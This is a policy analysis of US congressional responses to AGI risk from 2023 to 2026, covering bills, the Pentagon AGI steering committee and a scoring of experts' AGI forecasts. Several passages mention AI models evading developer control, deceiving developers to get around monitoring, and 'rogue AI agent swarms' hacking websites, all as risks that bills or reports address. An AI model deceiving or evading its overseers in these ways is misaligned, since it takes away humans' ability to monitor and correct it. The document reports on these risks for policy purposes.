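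Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, called the report a landmark and welcomed its support for more investment in AI standards, evaluations and research, which he may have thought would help with AGI too. His group might have seemed the most likely to complain, since it had praised the July 2023 Senate hearing for discussing existential risk. But he also had a practical reason to be gracious, because a small advocacy group gains little by attacking the members it hopes to persuade. Green-Lowe praised the report for taking risk seriously, while Chilson praised it for not being alarmist. Members of a bipartisan task force could reasonably count praise for nearly opposite reasons as a success, but it also suggests that they had left the hardest questions about risk open.

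### Why did the task force leave AGI out?

Disbelief probably explains some of the omission. Some of the 24 members may have considered AGI too remote or speculative for a report to Congress, and Obernolte's impatience with robot stories suggests he did not want to lead with it. But Lieu's signature rules out disbelief as an explanation for the whole group.

The need for consensus better explains why the task force made no recommendation. Members who agree that AGI is possible may want opposing policies, such as licensing developers or racing China, and a task force split evenly between the parties could easily have failed to agree on either. Something similar happened with state AI laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the report's cautious approach but complained that the task force "completely punts" on what to do about those laws.

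The need for consensus does not explain why the report has no chapter on AGI. The task force gave state laws a whole chapter even though it did not resolve the question. It could have done the same for AGI by setting out the competing definitions and forecasts and explaining why members disagreed. The lack of even a descriptive chapter suggests that AGI was a low priority for the group as a whole, whatever individual members feared.

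Members may also have thought the same policies would serve whether AGI came early or late. Harris and Toner had made that argument to the Senate three months before, and research on testing AI would be useful either way. But Toner's list also included transparency requirements for developers, and Fazlullah criticized the task force for not calling for them. The task force adopted the measures that burdened AI companies the least. If its members were relying on general AI policy to prepare the country for AGI, they chose a weaker version than its advocates had recommended.

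The task force had been working since February, but the USCC published its recommendation only four weeks before the task force's own report. That left little time to hear witnesses on an AGI program and negotiate a joint position. Bengio's and Amodei's testimony, by contrast, had been public for more than a year.

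## Did concern about AGI become law or spending?

Congress has written AGI into law, but only as something for the Pentagon to study. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials to prepare for AI that might "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Between 2023 and 2026, members also produced two outlines and three bills that would put duties on the companies building the most capable models, but none has become law. Congress has not set up the government program to race to AGI that the USCC recommended.

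### Licenses, then tests

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a plan for AI legislation in September 2023, less than two months after their hearing with Amodei, Bengio and Russell. Inside Privacy reported in *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) that the plan centered on a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Developers would have had to manage risks, undergo audits and be held accountable for harms such as privacy violations and deepfakes, according to *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals.

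The license would have covered advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. This avoided having to define AGI, because a company would have needed a license long before building it. Licensing also addressed Blumenthal's worry about systems escaping control, while liability addressed Hawley's concern about unaccountable corporations.

But the plan was an outline. Inside Privacy noted that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, and at the September 2024 hearing he was still promising the text soon. The two senators did not introduce a bill on advanced AI until September 2025, and it would have created a testing program instead of a licensing agency.

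In April 2024, a month before the Senate roadmap, four other senators sent Schumer's group their own framework for catastrophic AI risks. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine. A release from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described it as the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from future AI models. The framework covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks.

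The framework would have applied to general-purpose models, and to models meant for a dangerous field such as bioengineering, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies selling or renting large amounts of AI hardware would have had to report big customers to the government. Developers would have had to notify the government before training such a model and get a license before releasing it. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) lists the framework as "enacted", but it was a proposal attached to a letter and had no legal force.

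Bourgon's institute, MIRI, welcomed the framework and asked the senators to widen it. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI argued that a highly capable autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. The framework omitted this risk. Its computing threshold would probably have covered any AGI built in the next few years, but the license would have depended on whether the model could help someone make a weapon, not on whether its developer could control it.

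On December 19, 2024, five senators put much of this into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to evaluate models for national security risks. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the bill would also have required developers to follow standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and barred them from deploying risky models.

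The bill was introduced two days after the House task force's report and fifteen days before that Congress ended. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists no action after the bill's introduction. Romney was about to retire, so the sponsors can hardly have expected a vote and more likely wanted to leave their successors a text to work from. Five senators were nonetheless willing to sponsor a ban on releasing dangerous models.

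### A bill that names superintelligence

U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department run an evaluation program for advanced AI, which would gather data on how likely "adverse AI incidents" are, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to give the department information about such a model and let the department test it before release. The penalty for releasing a model without complying would be at least $1 million a day.

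The bill also defines artificial superintelligence as AI that works on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds people across most tasks, and might be able to change itself in ways that defeat human control. Most of that definition describes what Toner and Bengio called AGI. The Energy Department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage such a system if one seemed likely to arise, and the bill mentions nationalization as an option. Such a plan would have little point if AGI were fifty years away, so the bill reaches the third level of commitment, a request for preparation specific to AGI.

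Blumenthal presented the bill more modestly, citing threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A MIRI staff member called the bill "an exciting step toward preventing catastrophic and existential risks" in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Both descriptions are accurate. The bill's breadth may help it win votes from senators who care about jobs and have no opinion on superintelligence, but it also means that cosponsorship is weak evidence of what a senator expects from AI.

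Hawley, who had asked mostly about corporate power in 2023, had changed more than Blumenthal. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the two senators were writing to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked into public websites and removed any lingering doubt about the danger. They wanted a vote on the bill, which had been with the Senate Commerce Committee for almost a year.

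### Where the main safety bill stands

By then attention had moved to a House bill. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, who had led the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a stand-alone bill taken from a broader package called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Florida Republican Scott Franklin (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

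The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. The main duties begin when a company and its affiliates have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. Such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a private verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department must also assess whether the company's precautions are adequate.

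The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or "evading control" of its developer or user. The bill's critical safety incidents include loss of control and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. In 2024, Saunders had warned the Senate about this kind of deception.

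The precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. This resembles the drug-style review that Marcus suggested to Hirono in May 2023. The test is hard to apply to AGI because a developer could claim enormous benefits, such as cures for most diseases, and set them against a risk nobody can measure.

The bill's 22 definitions do not include AGI or superintelligence. The bill would still cover most routes to AGI, but it has two gaps.

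Under the revenue test, the main duties would not apply to a company that spent billions of dollars trying to build AGI but sold nothing until it succeeded, because it would not take in $50 million. The official in charge may also raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that training algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only an eighth as many in three years, so a model with the same abilities would fall below the threshold.

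| Proposal | Models covered | Main duty on developers | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | General-purpose models like GPT-4; high-risk uses | Get a license; undergo audits; accept liability | Outline |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or for dangerous fields | Give notice before training; get a license before release | Letter |
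| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Frontier models | Meet security and testing standards; hold back risky models | Introduced, then expired |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | Submit to federal testing before release | In a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for large companies | Publish a safety plan; undergo audits; report incidents | Awaiting a House committee vote in September 2026 |

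After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date and said the vote might not come until the following year (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*).

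The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Obernolte and Trahan will probably have to introduce theirs again. It would then go before a Democratic House, because Democrats won control of both chambers in November. Ted Lieu had privately urged his party's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if that happened, according to Solender.

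### What became of the race to AGI?

In early 2025, the USCC's commissioners took their report to lawmakers and administration officials. Congress was busy with a budget package, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later. Neither the defense act's provision on AGI nor the main AI bills of 2025 and 2026 would create the program the commission wanted. The commission's own top recommendation in 2025 was a different proposal.

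A similar idea appears in the *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* bill in the U.S. Senate (2025), by Mike Rounds, the Republican who had helped write the Senate roadmap. The bill would have had a Pentagon committee work out what resources the military would need to adopt AGI. The committee was to consider "new or novel funding mechanisms" such as purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. A purchase commitment serves much the same purpose as the multiyear contracts that the commission recommended. But Rounds was asking for a study of how to adopt AGI, not for a race to build it, and the passage on funding mechanisms did not become law.

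The Genesis Mission is more like the commission's proposal, at least on the surface. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, a year after the commission's report, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform, and use it to train scientific AI models and build AI agents that help with research. The department was to choose at least 20 scientific and technical challenges to work on, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials.

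The Genesis Mission borrows the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up science. The order does not make AGI a goal, and the mission could succeed completely by producing better reactors and new alloys, without producing a system that can do most of what people do. The commission wanted Congress "to establish and fund" its program, while the Genesis Mission rests on an executive order, which cannot appropriate money. The two efforts overlap somewhat, since the department works with AI companies and a large computing platform could help someone train more general models.

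By September 2026 Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, was using the comparison for nearly the opposite purpose. He said the AI industry needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### The provision that passed

Rounds's bill fared better than the commission's proposal. He introduced it on July 31, 2025, and that December negotiators from both chambers put a revised version into the annual defense bill, as DefenseScoop reported in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The defense bill became law on December 18.

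Rounds assigned named officials much the same task that the roadmap had left to unnamed committees, and he set a deadline. The negotiators kept his dates but changed much of the rest in the enacted text, which appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

| | Rounds's bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
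| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Resources | Needs, including new ways of funding them | "Broad resource requirements" |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Ethical, policy and technical guardrails; ways for people to override AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Deadlines | Set up by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027; end on December 31, 2027 | The same |

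The law mentions AGI repeatedly but doesn't define it, so it doesn't meet the roadmap's first request. The committee can still start on the policy the law requires, because that policy covers any AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including AI that approaches AGI. The committee must also forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and prepare ways to defend against their use of it.

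The enacted version is stronger on human control than the bill. Rounds asked for guardrails in general terms. The negotiators added an assessment of how commanders would keep oversight when they rely on AI and whether people could override it by technical or other means. The assessment still addresses a narrower problem than the one Bengio and Russell described to the Senate, because it concerns AI that the military uses rather than a system that escapes from the company developing it.

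The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services and the Pentagon's heads of research, intelligence, purchasing and finance. The committee's members have the authority to change what the Pentagon does but little spare time. The law does not require the committee to include an outside scientist or anyone from another department, such as Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

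Section 1535 reaches the fourth level of commitment, law or money for preparation specific to AGI. Its committee must report within fourteen months and close at the end of 2027, deadlines that suggest Congress did not think AGI was fifty years away. But the section provides no dedicated staff or budget, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in *The NDAA* (2026), so the committee must draw on what the Pentagon already has. They worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who will write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later.

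It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the first deadline, which was to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it had done so or that the committee had met. The Pentagon did not have to announce either event, so it may have met the deadline without saying so. Basumallik and colleagues calculated that even if the committee started on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027.

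Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, however, had written in a January 2026 memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". A committee that must write guardrails for AGI under him will find it easier to recommend faster adoption than restraint.

At least one senator, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, followed up with a letter to Hegseth in March 2026 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks wrote that many experts thought AI might soon match or surpass people at various tasks, including AI research. He added that nobody knew whether this would happen quickly or slowly and that the Pentagon should prepare for both. He asked for a staff briefing within 60 days.

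Banks asked better questions than those the USCC considered. He wanted to know whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress would accelerate sharply, whether this could give one country an enduring lead, and how the United States would detect that China was close to it. The commission's case for a race depended on the answers. Banks also asked how China might sabotage American AI development and how the United States could find a secret Chinese data center. But his letter is almost entirely about China, and he does not ask whether the United States could control its own AGI.

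In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that would revise the law on the Pentagon's AI research and add work on preparedness for AGI. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Senate and House drafts of the next defense bill also deal with autonomous weapons, AI purchasing and adversaries' AI.

### Why did so little pass?

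The easiest explanation to document is that top leaders doubt the danger. In September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence, President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Their doubts matter more than others' because the Speaker largely decides what the House votes on and the president can veto a bill.

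But both men dismissed only the danger of the technology, and a president who expects extremely powerful AI soon may still see no need for a safety law. In the post that used the word "hoax", Trump predicted that AI and data centers would be a greater economic engine than oil or the internet. Two weeks later, the White House issued what Robles called a "super intelligence" executive order (*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). An agreement with AI companies accompanied the order, and the vice president praised working with the industry rather than regulating it.

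Belief among ordinary members is harder to measure. The LessWrong essay's rough count of 20 believers is less than 4 percent of the 535 members of Congress, and it does not cover the many who have not spoken about AGI. A bill can also pass without a majority of believers if its other provisions appeal to enough members.

Fear of losing to China seems to make members wary of restraining American companies and more willing to study what AGI would mean for the military. Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge. The same fear helped draw attention to the Pentagon committee, which must study adversaries' pursuit of AGI, and Banks expresses it throughout his letter.

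Nearly every proposal had sponsors from both parties, so partisan disagreement only partly explains the outcome. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, much like the safety brakes that Blumenthal asked about in July 2023. But members could not agree on the terms of legislation. The FRONTIER Act's override of state laws alienated some Democrats and safety advocates, according to Roll Call. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, nevertheless cited Trahan's work on the bill as an example of what his party was doing about AI.

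The evidence on lobbying is weaker. Republican leaders clearly deferred to the industry in September 2026. Johnson wanted companies to police themselves, and Tillis, who rejected the "hoax" label, thought regulation should start with them. This doesn't prove that companies pressured either man, because someone who distrusts regulation would say the same without being lobbied. The companies also wanted different things. Altman had asked for licensing in 2023, and the September alarm began with people inside the labs. Showing that lobbying stopped a particular bill would require knowing what companies privately asked members to do.

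Passing any bill is also difficult. Most need 60 votes in the Senate, and Solender notes that Congress has not passed several major bipartisan laws in one session for years. It last did so in 2021 and 2022, after a pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The House then left for six weeks to campaign. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) called the window for action before the elections "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying.

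In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar on an AI bill they had not yet released, and he was unsure it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal likely to get a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, though the warnings were widely covered in the news.

Comparing Rounds's bill with Hawley's helps test these explanations. Both senators are Republicans, they introduced their bills two months apart in 2025, and both bills referred to AI at or above human level. Rounds's became law by December as part of the defense act, while Hawley's was still waiting for a vote a year later. The defense act is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, and a provision in it does not need its own floor time or 60 votes. That supports the view that procedure was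 the obstacle. But Rounds's bill also placed no requirements on AI companies and was intended to help the military compete with China, so the comparison cannot show how much of its success came from being in the defense act and how much from its contents.

When Congress first heard warnings about AGI, even the members who took them most seriously did not give their colleagues a bill to vote on in time, so procedure and hostile leaders cannot explain the earliest failures. Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce their licensing law in 2023 or 2024, so neither chamber could have blocked it on the floor. Romney's group took eight months to turn its framework into a bill, leaving two weeks before the bill would expire.

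## How have the timelines given to Congress held up?

Of the dated forecasts that experts gave Congress in 2023 and 2024, only Dario Amodei's warning about biological weapons had reached its deadline by December 2026. It has held up fairly well. By mid-2025, labs were adding safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would seriously help someone make such a weapon. The earliest AGI forecasts don't reach their deadlines until September 2027. Recent evidence makes the shorter AGI timelines more credible than they were at the time. But nobody will be able to score most of the AGI forecasts, because the witnesses rarely gave probabilities and had no agreed test for AGI.

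### The forecasts and their deadlines

The table lists the main forecasts from the three Judiciary hearings and the December 2023 Insight Forum. Where a witness gave a range, the deadline is the latest date in that range.

| Speaker | Date | Event forecast | Probability given | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | May 2023 | AGI, in "maybe" 50 years | None | 2073 | Open |
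| Marcus | May 2023 | Much more self-improvement by AI, in 2 years or 20 | None | 2043 | Partly under way |
| Amodei | July 2023 | AI able to supply every missing step for a biological attack, without safeguards, in 2–3 years | "Substantial risk" | July 2026 | Deadline passed; partly borne out |
| Amodei | July 2023 | Dangers from truly autonomous AI, somewhat later | None | None | No deadline to test |
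| Bengio | July 2023 | Human-level AI, in a few years to a couple of decades | None | About 2043 | Open |
| Russell | July 2023 | AGI, "on the horizon" for many researchers | None | None | No deadline to test |
| Russell, quoting Hassabis | December 2023 | Something like AGI, within a decade | Would not be surprised | About 2033 | Open |
| Bourgon, on researchers' views | December 2023 | Human-level AI, within a decade | Increasingly likely | December 2033 | Open |
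| Kaplan | December 2023 | Start of changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, within a decade | Might happen | December 2033 | Open |
| Ng | December 2023 | Human extinction caused by AI, within 100 years | Less than 1 in 10 million | 2123 | Open |
| Toner, on many insiders' views | September 2024 | AGI, in 10 or 20 years | None | September 2044 | Open |
| Toner, on some insiders' views | September 2024 | AGI, in 1–3 years | None | September 2027 | Open |
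| Saunders | September 2024 | AGI, in as little as 3 years | "Plausible" | September 2027 | Open |
| Saunders | September 2024 | Something potentially "catastrophically dangerous", within about 3 years | 10% or more | September 2027 | Open |

Only Ng and Saunders attached a number to a dated forecast. Ng meant his to illustrate a method, and nobody could score it if it were wrong because nobody would be alive.

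Senator Richard Blumenthal's July 2023 forecast was the clearest miss. He said superhuman AI was perhaps just a couple of years away, which none of the witnesses had told him, and it had not arrived by July 2025. He made a sounder prediction in May 2023, when, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he expected people to look back in a decade on ChatGPT and GPT-4 as they now do on the first clunky cell phones.

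### How well did Amodei's forecast do?

Amodei's forecast for mid-2025 to mid-2026 was about whether AI could help people make biological weapons, not whether anyone would use them.

The labs' safety reports suggest he had the timing about right. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence of the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, found that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason.

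These reports do not prove the forecast true, because being unable to rule out serious help is a weaker finding than showing that AI can supply every missing step. The safeguards also make the forecast harder to check, because the public never sees what the models would do without them. Amodei also runs one of the companies that decided its own model had come close to the danger he predicted, although OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about a different model.

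He also warned senators more bluntly that without restraints on AI by 2025 or 2026, "we're going to have a really bad time", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Congress passed no such restraints, and no large AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known. But the companies restrained their own models, so this was not a clean test of his warning either.

### Why nobody can score most of the AGI forecasts

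Saunders called AGI by September 2027 "plausible", a word that one person might use for a 5 percent chance and another for 60 percent. He could claim to have foreseen AGI if it arrives by then, but he would not be proven wrong if it doesn't. Bengio's range has the same weakness. AGI in either 2027 or 2042 would fit it, and because he also called his range plausible, even AGI in 2060 would not strictly contradict him.

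The lack of an agreed test is just as serious. By September 2027, an AI might be able to do nearly all office work but not fix a pipe or care for a patient. Whether it could do "most jobs", in Saunders's words, would depend on whether one counts occupations, workers or wages, and he did not specify which.

Professional forecasters still predict AGI without defining it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ended its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. The report otherwise grades its predictions unusually carefully. It counted two of its previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and it required a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

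Toner's two ranges described what insiders believed, so the date AGI arrives will show which of them were right, but not whether she reported their views correctly. Her testimony was accurate if many insiders expected AGI in 10 or 20 years and some expected it in one to three, even if all of them turn out to be wrong.

### What can one probability show?

Saunders's 10 percent can at least be turned into a score. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened:

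Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always forecasts 50 percent gets 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If nothing catastrophically dangerous exists by September 2027, Saunders gets 0.01, which is very good, and a skeptic who said 1 percent does slightly better. If it does exist, Saunders gets 0.81, which is terrible, although he would have been one of the few people to warn the Senate with a number. (He said "10 percent or more", so these scores treat him as having said exactly 10.)

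Neither score would show whether 10 percent was the right figure. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten, and checking that takes many forecasts. Ten are too few, because if ten unrelated events each have a 10 percent chance, there is about a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of them will happen.

If AGI has not arrived by September 2027, that should therefore change few minds. Suppose a senator thinks Saunders's 10 percent and the skeptic's 1 percent are equally likely to be right. The senator should still give Saunders's figure a 48 percent chance of being right if AGI has not arrived by then, and a 91 percent chance if it has.

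Judges would also have to agree on whether the event had happened, since a system can be potentially dangerous for years without harming anyone. One possible danger is AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, assessed this risk in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. One judge could reasonably cite the first finding against Saunders, and another could cite the second in his favor.

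### What the evidence of late 2026 suggests

The best recent evidence on whether AGI is near concerns AI's contribution to its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study, from August to October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, which ran the study, reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

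AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's evidence, much of which came from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

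Timelines depend heavily on the exact figure. Suppose AGI was ten years away at the old pace. If the speed-up lasted and applied to everything AGI requires, AGI would be about nine years away at 1.1 times the old pace, seven at 1.4, five at 2 and three and a half at 2.9. AGI would come sooner still if AI's help kept growing. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

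Three and a half years after Marcus testified, AI seems to be speeding up the work of building better AI, although people still direct that work. This is nearer the early end of his estimate of two to 20 years for self-improvement, and it makes his guess of 50 years for AGI harder to defend.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, treated METR's estimate as a major surprise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect that in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, a lab will have AI that it would rather use on its own than employ a team of the world's best human researchers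 with no AI. They also put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

If they are right, the insiders who told Toner one to three years will have been close, and so will Saunders. But a result so unlikely under the model can mean that the world has changed quickly or that the measurement is too high, and Lifland and colleagues had not settled on why their model was wrong. They published quickly and acknowledged that the modeling might contain mistakes. METR's report was also the largest influence on their new forecasts, so the two are not independent evidence.

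Their forecasts had already moved several times that year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that can replace a lab's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. One reason was that he now thought METR's time horizon, the length of coding task, in human working time, that a model can complete, doubled every four months rather than every 5.5. That raises the growth over a year from about 4.5-fold to eightfold. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, less than three months before the sharp revision.

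A larger panel gave a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile across non-physical work. The AI also had to cost no more than five times as much as a person, Lee reports. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, both assuming that AI reaches this level this century.

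The AI Futures Project expects its milestone about two decades sooner than the panel does, and differing definitions don't explain the gap, since the project's milestone requires an AI that beats top experts and so demands at least as much skill. Timing explains some of it, because the panel answered between April 20 and May 11, six months before METR reported the acceleration. The panelists' record on shorter-term forecasts also counts against them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggested that when those leaders said something would take six months, listeners should have expected it to take six to 18.

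AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) looks like evidence on the other side. By September it had settled five prominent predictions, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by then. But five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence about forecasters in general. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd's comparison gives credit for being close. Being close matters more for Congress, because a senator who prepared for something in 2025 that arrived in 2026 would have lost little.

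Overall, the evidence favors the early half of Bengio's range over Marcus's 50 years. It does not show that AGI will arrive by September 2027, and both the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute still treat AGI as a future development.

### Which testimony was the best guide?

Amodei's testimony was the most useful to legislators in the three years after July 2023. He named a particular danger, said it could be expected within a short period, and explained the trend behind his forecast. He also recommended testing models before release and researching how to test them, which would help even if his date was wrong. A senator who had acted on this advice would have had a testing program in place when the labs began to worry about their own models in 2025.

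Amodei was also right about the general direction of AI. When Blumenthal asked about Auto-GPT, the program that had frightened Marcus in May, Amodei answered that such systems, which take actions on the internet, were not very effective yet but "may be a taste of the future". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that by early 2026, agents that write software had become far more useful and popular.

On AGI itself, Bengio gave more useful advice than Marcus, because he told senators to prepare for the early end of a wide range of dates without promising that AGI would arrive that soon. Marcus was right that AGI was not close enough to arrive by mid-2026, and a senator who heard only that would not have been misled by hype. But that senator would have had little reason to expect that AI might be doing part of the labs' research by then.

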